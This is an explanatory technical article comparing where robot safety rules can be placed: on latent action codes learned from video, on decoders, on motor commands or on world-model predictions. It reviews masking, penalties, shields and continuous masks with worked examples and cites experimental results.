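# Forbidding unsafe robot actions: rules on learned action codes compared with rules on motor commands

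## What is a learned action code, and where can a safety rule be placed?

A latent action code, or code for short, is a learned symbol or vector that a robot's control software outputs in place of a motor command. A second learned function, the decoder, turns the code into motor commands. Codes are appealing mainly because software can learn them from video alone. Video of people and robots handling objects is plentiful, but very little of it comes with a record of motor commands. A rule that forbids unsafe movements can apply to the codes, the decoder or the motor commands, and a rule that looks the same in two of these places may permit different movements.

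### One decision, from image to movement

Suppose a robot arm is holding a full cup of coffee and is told to put it on a shelf. The policy, the function that selects what to do next, takes a camera image and the instruction and outputs a code, such as entry 5 from a list of eight. Entry 5 has no name, but in training it happened to accompany clips in which something moved upward. The decoder takes entry 5, usually with the current image or joint positions, and outputs numbers, such as a two-centimeter displacement of the gripper or a target angle for each joint. Those numbers are the command, and the control space is the set of all possible commands. The controller converts the command into motor torque and the arm moves, which may spill the coffee.

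Harm occurs only at the end of this chain, so a rule on any earlier step works to the extent that the step predicts the physical effect.

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software improves by trial and error. The state is the situation at one moment, such as positions, speeds and nearby objects. A robot rarely has the full state, so it works from observations such as camera images. After each action the environment returns a reward, a number that measures progress on the task, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A cost is a separate number that measures harm, such as 1 for every collision. Designers can subtract the cost from the reward or require that the total cost stay under a limit. Many policies that start from video learn by imitation, without a reward, but the terms state and policy still apply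 to them.

### How software learns codes from video

Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *From Video to Control*, a survey of robot learning from video, set out the recipe that most latent action models share. An inverse model takes two frames of a video and infers a code for the change between them. A forward model takes the earlier frame and the code and predicts the later frame. In symbols,

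$$z_t = I(x_t, x_{t+k}), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+k} = F(x_t, z_t),$$

where $I$ is the inverse model, $F$ is the forward model, $x_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $k$ is the number of steps between the two frames, $z_t$ is the code and the hat marks a prediction. Training reduces the difference between the predicted later frame and the real one. Nobody has to label an action, because the video already contains the right answer.

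If the code $z_t$ could hold unlimited information, the inverse model could copy the whole later frame into it, and the forward model could read the frame back out. Designers therefore add a bottleneck. Some penalize the amount of information in a continuous vector. Others use a codebook, a short list of learned vectors, and replace the inverse model's output with the nearest entry. Because the forward model already has the earlier frame, a code with limited capacity is most useful when it holds only what changed.

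Besides what the robot or person did, a learned action code can absorb other changes in a video, including camera motion, lighting, other people and passively moving objects (Zheng and colleagues). A code that partly represents a moving background is a poor target for a safety rule. *Segment to Focus* (2026) tested codes on four simulated tasks with visual distractors. When the training loss covered only the pixels of the simulated body, a code of 256 numbers predicted the true actions at least as well as a code of 1,024 numbers trained on the whole image. (The paper calls this restriction a mask. It covers part of an image, unlike the masks that remove actions from a policy's choices.)

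### ViPRA, a concrete case

Routray, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *ViPRA*, built a robot policy along these lines. They trained the latent action model on 198,000 clips of people handling objects and about as many robot clips, all without action labels. Their inverse model takes in a whole clip at once so that it can use the surrounding frames to tell picking up from putting down. For each time step it outputs several tokens, each chosen from the same codebook of 8 entries. Two tokens per step allow 64 possible codes, and four allow 4,096.

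The training loss adds up three comparisons between predicted and real frames: pixel difference, perceptual similarity, and optical flow, which is the estimated motion of each pixel from frame to frame. The flow term enters only after 60,000 of the 240,000 training steps, once the predicted frames are good enough for the comparison to be stable. Without the flow term, the error of a probe that predicts real robot actions from the learned representation rose from 0.84 to 0.92.

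To test what the codes represent, Routray and colleagues took codes from a clip with upward motion and fed them to the forward model with the opening frame of a clip with downward motion. The predicted video moved upward. This suggests that the codes carry the direction of motion, but the test involved only predicted video, not motors. Their count of codebook use is more informative for drafting a ban. The use of certain entries varied systematically with the direction of motion, and so did their position in the token sequence. Banning "entry 5" wherever it occurs would therefore not remove one particular kind of movement.

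The inverse model needs future frames, which a robot does not have while it is operating. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter video-language model that takes the two latest frames and a written instruction. It predicts both the image 14 steps ahead and the codes for the steps in between.

The team used robot data only after this, in a stage called grounding. They fine-tuned the model on 100 to 200 teleoperated demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot while the system records the commands. For their real single-arm tasks, they used 180 per task. Grounding supplies information that video lacks. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, point out that video from human-worn cameras records no robot commands and that images alone cannot fully determine forces and contact. A limit on grip force, for example, probably has no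 reliable counterpart in codes learned only from pixels. With these few demonstrations, the model averaged 54.1% success on three real tasks, compared with 40.1% for π0, a policy whose training data included 970,000 labeled robot trajectories.

The fine-tuned model outputs 14 commands at a time. Each command has 7 numbers if it specifies a gripper displacement and 8 if it specifies absolute joint positions. In the real-robot tests, the arm carried out the first seven commands before the model processed a new image, so a safety check that ran only when a new image arrived would have had to cover seven movements in advance.

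A safety rule cannot ban a learned action code while ViPRA is controlling a robot, because no codes are present at run time. The paper's abstract describes a decoder that maps latent actions to robot commands, but in the method section the decoder does not take the codes as input. It starts from random noise and refines it over ten steps into a sequence of commands, guided by the images and the instruction. The codes influence these commands through pretraining, where they help shape the network. In a version of ViPRA with discrete commands, average success on four simulated tasks fell from 69.8% to 60.7% when pretraining left the codes out.

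### Which systems still use codes when the robot runs

ViPRA is not unusual in this. Zheng and colleagues compare latent-action systems by how long the code stays in use. In LAPA, an influential early design, a model is first trained to predict codes, and then its output layer is replaced with one that produces motor commands. In UniVLA, the policy still outputs codes, and a small decoder converts each into motor commands. In CLASP, from 2019, a planner searches for a sequence of codes whose predicted result matches a goal image.

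Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) went further in *WALA* by making the policy's latent actions the only input to the part of the network that generates commands. Everything that reaches the motors therefore passes through the codes, as a rule on codes would require. But these codes are continuous vectors, so a designer cannot choose which to forbid from a list and would have to define a forbidden region in a space with no labeled axes.

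| System | Form of the code | Role on the running robot | What a ban on codes could act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASP | Continuous vector | A planner searches over codes; a small network maps them to commands | Regions of the code space, during planning |
| LAPA | Codebook entries | None | Nothing |
| ViPRA | Several entries per step, codebook of 8 | None | Nothing |
| UniVLA | Codebook entries | The policy outputs codes and a decoder converts them | Single codes or combinations |
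| WALA | Continuous vectors, one per command | Only input to the command generator | Regions of the code space |

The last column is an inference from the designs.

Codes can also be learned from sources other than unlabeled video. Zheng and colleagues mention CLAM and LAOM, which add action labels while the codes are being learned, and villa-X, which adds the robot's joint readings and actions. Other codes come entirely from robot demonstrations, as compressed versions of recorded command sequences, or from practice in a simulator, where the software learns reusable skills. Most experiments on safety rules use codes from demonstrations or simulated practice. Their results should be applied to video-trained codes with some caution, because a code learned by compressing commands is more closely tied to the motors than one learned from changes in a picture.

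### Four places for a rule

A simple safety rule might require the gripper to stay below a certain speed when a person is within reach. A designer can put this rule in any of four places.

A safety rule can apply to the codes. A mask removes a code from the policy's choices, while a penalty attaches a negative reward or a cost to the code but leaves it available. Both methods take little compute when the codebook is small, and they act before the decoder has computed anything. However, it is hard to know which codes to forbid. Zheng and colleagues describe learned codes as hard to inspect or constrain to physically valid behavior, and the same code can decode to a slow movement in one posture and a fast one in another.

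A designer can instead build the rule into the decoder during training, so that it outputs a slow enough command for any code. Zheng and colleagues suggest something close to this: the grounding module may have to encode joint limits, collision avoidance and the feasibility of contact, and a purely statistical mapping from codes to commands may not be enough. The policy can then pick any code, provided that the decoder behaves as intended in every state.

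A check on commands sits after the decoder, outside the policy, and blocks or changes any command that breaks the speed limit. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses a separate shield of this kind for each type of robot body and deliberately keeps it apart from the learned components. Such a check needs no information about how the policy produced the command. The Franka arms in the ViPRA experiments had a rudimentary one built in. When Routray and colleagues ran LAPA on the hardware, sudden jumps in motor torque triggered the arm's emergency brake. By that stage LAPA outputs commands in 255 bins per dimension, and the researchers attribute the jumps to small changes in the image, often around a moment of contact, that shifted the output from one bin to another. The brake used neither codes nor images, but it interrupted the task, and the team left policies with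 discrete commands out of its physical comparisons.

Finally, a designer can use a world model, which predicts the next observation, or a learned summary of it, from the current one and an action. The rule then applies to the predicted result, such as whether the gripper will be moving too fast near the person half a second from now. A prediction can't block an action by itself, so it is used to inform a mask or penalty on codes, the training of a decoder, or a check on commands. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* cites DreamAvoid, which samples several candidate command sequences, predicts the short-term consequences of each and intervenes only in a critical phase of the task. A latent action model already contains such a predictor, since its forward model can generate video from any sequence of codes, and Routray and colleagues propose using theirs for planning. Such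 video may not be reliable enough for safety decisions, however. Zheng and colleagues warn that a forward model may show an object moving without any contact that could have moved it.

Designers can put safety rules in more than one of these places. The system in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* uses a learned model to rank candidate actions, places a shield after the model, and adds a series of fallbacks.

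### Latent actions and latent states

Much of the research called "latent safety" concerns latent states rather than latent action codes. "Latent" only means that a quantity is learned and internal. A latent action code represents what the robot does, or what changed between two frames. A latent state is a learned summary of the robot's situation, and a world model typically predicts how it changes.

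*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) is a typical example. An encoder compresses camera images, a written safety constraint and the robot's joint readings into a latent state. A second network, the critic, assigns a safety value, and a third proposes a safe action. In one version, the filter draws 100 slightly altered copies of the policy's intended action and 100 proposals from the safe-action network, discards those with an unacceptable value and executes the remaining one closest to the intended action. This takes about 220 milliseconds per step, roughly five times as long as switching directly to the safe action. The filter's description of the situation is latent, but the actions it replaces are ordinary ones, so in the scheme above it is a check on commands that uses a predictive model.

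One system can use both kinds of latent, for instance when a mask chooses which codes to allow based on the latent state. Errors in the latent state then become errors in the rule. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares filters that use different latent states on the same visual world model. The filter using the planner's own latent state and the one using a state trained jointly with safety labels both refused so many safe actions that the planner stopped short of most goals. A filter with a separately trained safety encoder prevented most contacts and let the planner reach as many goals as it did with no filter, but more episodes ended with the robot touching a wall than under the other filters.

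## How do masks, penalties and shields work on ordinary actions?

Researchers developed masks, penalties and shields on ordinary actions, such as the moves of a game character or the thrust of a drone.

### Masking a list of actions

A policy that picks from a list gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $l_i$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}.$$

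Suppose a gripper has three actions, lower, hold and raise, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, so softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When a person puts a hand under the gripper, a rule forbids lowering. The mask replaces the first logit with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, whose exponential is effectively zero. The other two exponentials add up to 3.72, so the probabilities become 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The mask divides the probability of lowering between the other two actions in proportion to their original probabilities, so holding is still about 2.7 times as likely as raising.

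The mask also changes what the policy learns. Policy gradient methods, the training algorithms used in most of the work below, raise the probability of actions that led to a high return, the total reward over an episode. Suppose the policy chooses to hold and the return is 1. Without a mask, the gradient on the three logits is (−0.67, +0.76, −0.09), so training reduces the logit for lowering even though the policy did not try it. With the mask, the gradient is (0, +0.27, −0.27). The forbidden logit gets no gradient because the mask replaces that logit with a constant, so training in this state neither encourages nor discourages lowering.

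Systems that played StarCraft II and Dota 2 already used such masks, but their developers described them only briefly. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gave the first detailed account and a short proof that the masked gradient is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. The proof holds because, in each state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

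The mask has to be applied both when the policy chooses an action and when the learning update is computed. Huang and Ontañón also tried a version that used the mask only to choose actions. It scored about as well as the version that masked both steps, or better, but its policy changed far more from one update to the next. On the largest map, it needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for the version that masked both steps.

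### Masks and penalties as the list grows

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in a small real-time strategy game, where the policy had to send a worker to harvest resources. At each step, the policy selected a unit by choosing its map square, then chose an action and its details. Usually only two squares held a suitable unit, so a random choice of square was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.35% on the largest. They tested penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for an invalid choice, while each harvest and each delivery earned a reward of 1.

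| Map | Squares to choose from | Best return with any penalty | Return with a mask | Return after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

Each figure is an average over four training runs. On the three larger maps, the penalized policies mostly learned to avoid invalid choices, with counts close to zero, but they learned almost nothing else. Measuring only rule violations would therefore make the penalties look successful.

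The size of the penalty was also hard to set. On the smallest map, the policy achieved the maximum return with a penalty of 0.01 but a return of zero with a penalty of 1. Huang and Ontañón think the large penalty discouraged the policy from exploring.

An invalid choice in this game does nothing, but an unsafe command to a robot moves a real arm. A robot that learns only from penalties has to carry out some unsafe actions before the penalties can take effect, so the case for a mask on a robot is stronger than it appears from these scores. However, the game's rules determined which units the policy could command, so getting the mask right took no extra work, while no set of rules lists a robot's safe movements in each situation.

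### How training without a mask suppresses valid actions

Huang and Ontañón's proof shows that masking is sound, but it does not explain why training without a mask goes so badly. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism. If a character starts in a long corridor with a staircase at the end, the action "descend" is useless throughout the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. The same network parameters determine its probability at the staircase, so "descend" has become very unlikely by the time the character first reaches the staircase and needs it.

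To make this exact, write the logit of action $a$ as $z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$. Here $\phi(s)$ is the vector of features that the network computes for state $s$, and $w_a$ is a vector of weights for that action. Suppose $a$ is invalid in every state visited so far but valid in an unvisited state $s^*$. One training step then changes its logit in $s^*$ by

$$\Delta z_a(s^*) = -\eta\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[c(s)\,\phi(s)\big], \qquad c(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,|A(s,a)|,$$

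where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the average runs over visited states, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much better or worse $a$ is than the policy's average action in $s$. If the features of $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states, the logit falls, although the policy has never tried $a$ in $s^*$.

Let $K_T$ be the sum of these falls over $T$ training steps, and let all $n$ actions start out equally likely. Then

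$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

The logit of $a$ has dropped by $K_T$, which multiplies its exponential by $e^{-K_T}$. The changes to all $n$ logits in a state add up to zero and the exponential function is convex, so the sum in the softmax denominator can't fall below its starting value. The probability of $a$ is therefore at most $e^{-K_T}$ times what it was. With 43 actions and $K_T = 5$, it drops from 0.023 to at most 0.00016.

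The bound assumes that the invalid action has a lower expected return than the best valid one in every visited state, and that the features of $s^*$ keep overlapping with those of the visited states. It also assumes that the logits are linear in features that stay fixed during training, which Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge is untrue of deep networks. They checked the overlap indirectly, by comparing the network's features in states where an action was valid with those in states where it was not, and reported correlations between 0.4 and 0.8.

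The decay is also exponential in the accumulated push $K_T$, which is not the same as training time. Each push is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so the pushes weaken as the action becomes rare there. The theorem alone does not determine how fast $K_T$ grows.

A common remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability across actions. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a floor of $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$ for the suppressed probability, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\beta$ the weight of the bonus and $\gamma$ the discount factor for later rewards. At the settings of their largest model ($\beta = 0.002$, $\gamma = 0.999$) and with a maximum reward of 1, this floor is $e^{-500{,}000}$, which is too small to provide a useful guarantee in practice.

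In experiments with Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, "descend" works only on a staircase and after the player has killed eight monsters on the floor. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In a maze with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door also fell without a mask, from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

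The final scores were much closer than these figures suggest. After a billion steps of Craftax, the strongest architecture averaged 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, while the simplest averaged 26.9 without and 30.4 with. On a smaller version of the game, the strongest architecture did slightly better without a mask. Suppression here mostly delayed learning rather than preventing it, because the policy eventually reached enough staircases by chance. A robot with a few hundred practice runs might not recover.

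The mechanism suggests that penalties could suppress an action even where it is safe. A penalty makes the action's advantage more negative in unsafe states, which increases $c(s)$ and therefore the push in states where the action would be safe. Suppose a robot's action for pressing downward is dangerous near a person but necessary for closing a lid. Penalizing the action near people could make it disappear at the lid as well. This is an inference from the formula that the Craftax results don't test, because the invalid actions there had no effect and carried no penalty.

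A policy trained with a mask never learns which actions are valid, so it performs worse when the mask is removed. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask, the Craftax score fell to −0.9. Huang and Ontañón's policies kept between 43% and 84% of their return without the mask, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the task.

Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict whether each action was valid, as well as to choose one. They weighted each prediction by how much an error would change the policy's behavior. The strongest architecture scored 43.2 when it used these predictions instead of the true mask. The predictions were 99% accurate, which may be good enough for a game. But if the errors were spread evenly over 43 actions, there would be one wrong entry in every two or three states. A safety rule would also need weights that account for the harm an error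 could cause.

### Shields that list safe actions and shields that correct unsafe ones

A mask is only as reliable as the judgments about which actions are unsafe. Judgments that look only one step ahead can come too late. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute judgments that take later steps into account.

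Their method needs a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". The abstraction is a simplified model with finitely many states that covers everything the real environment might do. The algorithm combines the two into a game in which, each round, the environment makes any move the abstraction permits and the system responds with an action. It then finds every state from which the system can avoid a violation forever, however the environment moves. An action is safe if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

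Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-liter water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 liters per second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 liter per second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so opening it can add up to 6 liters before it can be closed again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, even if the tank would not overflow in the next second.

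A shield can be preemptive or post-posed. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from at each step, so it works like a mask whose safety checks account for later steps. A post-posed shield waits for the policy's choice and changes it only if it is unsafe. This works even on a policy that has stopped learning. The policy can also rank several actions, in which case the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. A post-posed shield has to stay in place after training because the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions. Shields can also check skills that last several steps instead of single actions.

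Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield never lets the system violate the specification and never forbids more than it must. Both results depend on the abstraction of the environment. If the real environment does something the abstraction rules out, the safety guarantee no longer holds. If the abstraction is coarse, the shield forbids actions that a more precise model would show to be harmless.

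The tests covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. Each shield with a reported computation time took at most two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. These specifications were short and their abstractions small, and the computation needed grows quickly with the size of both.

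### Replacement, projection and masking

A shield that corrects an action must replace it with another. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 papers on methods with hard safety guarantees and sorts the methods by what happens to an unsafe action. All the methods rely on a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if the system has verified that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The function may equal 0 for a safe action but must never equal 1 for an unsafe one.

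Replacement substitutes a different safe action for the unsafe one, without regard to what the policy proposed. The substitute can be a random draw from the safe actions or the output of a failsafe controller, such as one that brings the robot to a stop. Projection solves a small optimization problem to find the safe action closest to the proposal:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat a) = 1.$$

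Masking restricts the policy to the set of safe actions. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues proposed a simple mask that rescales the full range of actions to the safe range.

Suppose a gripper can move along one axis at −1 to 1 meter per second, and near a person only speeds from −0.25 to 0.25 are safe. The policy proposes 0.4. Projection changes this to 0.25, failsafe replacement changes it to 0, and random replacement picks any speed in the safe range. The rescaling mask multiplies every proposed speed by a quarter, which gives 0.1. It would also reduce a proposal of 0.2 to 0.05, even though 0.2 is already safe. Projection and replacement leave safe proposals unchanged.

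Projection needs a meaningful distance between actions, and a list of unrelated actions may not have one. Rescaling needs a safe set that is a box with the same center as the full range.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three approaches on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. All three approaches prevented every violation, while the unprotected policies still broke the rules after their performance stopped improving. On the drone task, replacement with random safe actions earned the highest average reward, ahead of projection and masking, and intervened least often.

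The benchmark ranking is only limited evidence against masking, because both tasks are small and the continuous mask was the crude rescaling described above. The survey also found no studies of masking in robot manipulation, but one of replacement and two of projection.

Two studies reached different results on whether to penalize the policy when a safety check overrides it. In Krasowski and colleagues' drone task, the penalty raised the reward and reduced interventions for both replacement and projection. In the larger of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the policy found the best route only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty. Whether a penalty helps probably depends on how close the best route runs to forbidden actions. Projection can distort what the policy learns, because it maps many different proposals to the same action on the edge of the safe set.

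### Masks for continuous commands

Motor commands are usually continuous, and their safe ranges are rarely boxes. A drone's rotors share the work of lifting and turning, so the safe thrust of one depends on the thrust of the others. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed three masks that work with any convex safe set, or with a broad class of them. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.)

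The ray mask draws a line from the center $c$ of the safe set through the proposed action $a$ and shrinks the action along that line:

$$a' = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c).$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ are the distances from the center to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full action space, in the direction of $a$. If these distances are 0.4 and 1, a proposal at distance 0.5 from the center moves to distance 0.2. Every proposal lands inside the safe set, and no two proposals land on the same action.

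The generator mask requires the safe set to be a zonotope, a symmetric convex shape that consists of a center and a number of line segments called generators. The policy outputs one number between −1 and 1 for each generator, and the mask computes

$$a' = c + G\beta,$$

where $\beta$ holds the policy's numbers and the columns of the matrix $G$ are the generators. Any $\beta$ in this range gives a safe command. This makes the mask a kind of decoder, and Stolz and colleagues call the space of $\beta$ a latent action space. Unlike the decoders of the previous section, it is a formula that the system recomputes from the safe set in each state, with nothing learned. The same $\beta$ can therefore produce different commands in different states.

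The distributional mask is the method most similar to the softmax mask. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe set and rescales the rest. The system has no formula for sampling from the resulting distribution, so it uses a random walk inside the safe set. The exact gradient is also too hard to compute, so Stolz and colleagues leave out one of its terms.

They tested the masks on four simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each method. In Seeker, a point has to reach a goal behind an obstacle. Two tasks involve stabilizing a drone, one in two dimensions and one in three. In Walker2D, a two-legged figure has to walk without exceeding a limit on the combined power of its joints. They compared the masks with a standard policy without protection and with a method that replaces unsafe actions with random safe ones. The table gives the average return, where higher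 is better.

| Method | Seeker | 2D drone | 3D drone | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |
| Share of actions allowed | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% |

Replacement did about as well as the masks on the drone tasks but much worse on Seeker and Walker2D. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masks have an advantage when the safe set is not too small. Walker2D does not fit this pattern, because the masks were far ahead even though its allowed set was the smallest. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 993 for the ray mask.

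The unprotected policy scored very low on Walker2D partly because any violation ended the episode. When Stolz and colleagues removed the power limit, the standard policy did slightly better than the ray mask, but almost all its actions exceeded that limit.

On the 2D drone, Stolz and colleagues found that often no usable box fitted inside the safe set, which made the rescaling mask unsuitable for that task. Better masks take more computing time, however. On Walker2D, the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as the standard policy, replacement 2.5 times and the ray mask 2.7 times. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so the researchers left it out.

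### What each method must know about the effects of actions

Of these methods, only a penalty can work without predicting an action's effect, because it is applied after harm has occurred. The other methods need differing amounts of information about the effect before the robot acts.

| Method | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|
| Penalty | A signal that a violation has occurred |
| Mask on a list | A verdict on every action in the current state |
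| Learned mask | Correct verdicts to train on, and a tolerance for errors |
| Shield from a specification | A finite model of everything the environment might do |
| Replacement by a failsafe action | A verdict on the proposed action, and one action that is certainly safe |
| Projection | The limits of the safe set, and a distance between actions |
| Ray mask | The center of a convex safe set, and its edge in every direction |
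| Generator mask | A zonotope that lies inside the safe set, with the same number of generators in every state |
| Distributional mask | A convex safe set, and time to draw samples from it |

Replacing an unsafe action with a failsafe one requires the least of any method that guarantees safety. Krasowski and colleagues note that it may be the only feasible choice when there is no time to compute the whole safe set. The guarantee still depends on a model that covers every relevant behavior of the real system, including disturbances. They conclude that hard guarantees are impossible without such a model.

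The safety check also requires the current state. Krasowski and colleagues assume the system can observe it fully. In the Seaquest experiment, the policy received only the screen's pixels, but the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A robot with only camera images would have to estimate such quantities, and any error would affect the shield's decisions.

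## When does banning a code mean the same as banning a command?

Masks and shields require each action to be classified as safe or unsafe in the current state. For a motor command, the classification follows from the robot's physics and the safety rule. A learned code has no physical effect until the decoder turns it into a motor command, so the code has to be classified by the command it produces. A rule on codes is in effect derived from a rule on commands, and it can be derived incorrectly.

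### Faithful rules

Write the decoder as

$$a = d(s, z),$$

where $s$ is the state, $z$ the code and $a$ the resulting command. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of commands that the safety rule allows in state $s$. The safe codes in that state are then

$$Z_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, z : d(s,z) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \,\}.$$

A rule on codes is faithful if, in every state, it allows exactly the codes in $Z_{\text{safe}}(s)$. A rule can fail through a false permit, which allows a code whose command is unsafe in the current state, or a false ban, which forbids a code whose command is safe. False permits cause accidents, while false bans mostly reduce performance, so a designer who cannot have a faithful rule will usually prefer false bans. The safety function of Krasowski and colleagues can produce false bans but not false permits.

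The definition applies only if a decoder takes codes as input while the robot is running. LAPA has no such decoder, so it has no set of safe codes under this definition. Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, tried adding a decoder on top of the code layer, but the policy performed better without it.

A fixed ban allows the same set of codes, $M$, in every state. It is faithful exactly when $M$ equals the set of safe codes, $Z_{\text{safe}}(s)$, in every state $s$. A faithful fixed ban therefore exists only if the set of safe codes never changes, and in that case banning every code outside the set is faithful. If the set does change, some code is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Forbidding that code causes a false ban in the first state, and allowing it causes a false permit in the second.

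The set of banned codes can change from state to state because the decoder turns the same code into different commands, or because the rule forbids a command in one state and allows it in another. Rules on motor commands can vary with the state or stay fixed. In their experiments, Stolz and colleagues used safe sets that depended on the state and, for a limit on power supply, one set that applied throughout.

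### A gripper near a wall

Suppose a gripper is 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 cm from a wall and must stay at least 1 cm away. The policy has three codes that each move the gripper toward the wall. The quarter code decodes to a quarter of the current distance, the 3-cm code always decodes to 3 cm, and the three-quarter code decodes to three quarters of the current distance. The table gives the remaining distance after each move.

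| Distance before the move | Quarter code | 3-cm code | Three-quarter code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.75 cm, unsafe | hits the wall, unsafe | 0.25 cm, unsafe |
| 2 cm | 1.5 cm | hits the wall, unsafe | 0.5 cm, unsafe |
| 4 cm | 3 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 8 cm | 6 cm | 5 cm | 2 cm |
| 16 cm | 12 cm | 13 cm | 4 cm |

Of the 15 pairs of distance and code, 5 are unsafe. Every code is unsafe at 1 cm, so a fixed ban can avoid false permits only by removing all three codes, which also bans the 10 safe pairs. A designer might ban only the 3-cm and three-quarter codes, which look the most dangerous. This leaves 1 false permit, the quarter code at 1 cm. It also causes 6 false bans, because both banned codes are safe at 4, 8 and 16 cm.

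| Rule | False permits | False bans | Distances with no code left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 0 | none |
| Fixed ban on the 3-cm and three-quarter codes | 1 | 6 | none |
| Fixed ban on all codes | 0 | 10 | all |
| Exact state-dependent mask | 0 | 0 | 1 cm |
| State-dependent mask with a 0.6-cm margin | 0 | 3 | 1 and 2 cm |

These counts weight all pairs equally, but a real robot would encounter some pairs more often. If the task keeps the gripper close to the wall most of the time, the single false permit could cause more trouble than the six false bans.

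The 3-cm code always produces the same command, but a fixed ban on it is still wrong under the wall rule because the safe commands change with the distance. Under a rule that no single movement may exceed 2 cm, the safe commands are the same at every distance, so a fixed ban on the 3-cm code is right. No fixed ban is right for the quarter and three-quarter codes, though, because each is safe at some distances and unsafe at others. The quarter code breaks the limit when the wall is 16 cm away, where it moves the gripper 4 cm. The three-quarter code is within the limit at 1 and 2 cm and over it at 4, 8 and 16 cm.

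A decoder can also change in step with the rule. If the quarter code meant a quarter of the distance to the 1-cm line instead of to the wall, it would be safe at every distance, although its command would still vary. The generator mask of Stolz and colleagues works this way. So a fixed rule on codes requires only that each code always be safe or always be unsafe, even if its meaning changes.

### What a state-dependent mask has to compute

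An exact state-dependent mask is faithful in the wall example. To build it, the system decodes all three codes at the current distance and tests the resulting commands against the wall rule. A check on the final command also needs the decoder and the command rule, but it uses them once per decision instead of three times. The advantage of the mask is that the policy can divide its probability among the allowed codes, rather than have another component override its choice.

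A designer can do some of this work in advance. In the wall example, the designer can calculate that the quarter code is safe at 1⅓ cm or more and the other two at 4 cm or more, so the robot needs only those two thresholds. This calculation is easy because the decoder is a short formula. If the decoder were a neural network, the designer would have to test it in many states or train another network to predict whether each code is safe. The training examples for that second network would still come from the decoder and the command rule, and the thresholds or predictions would go out of date whenever either changed.

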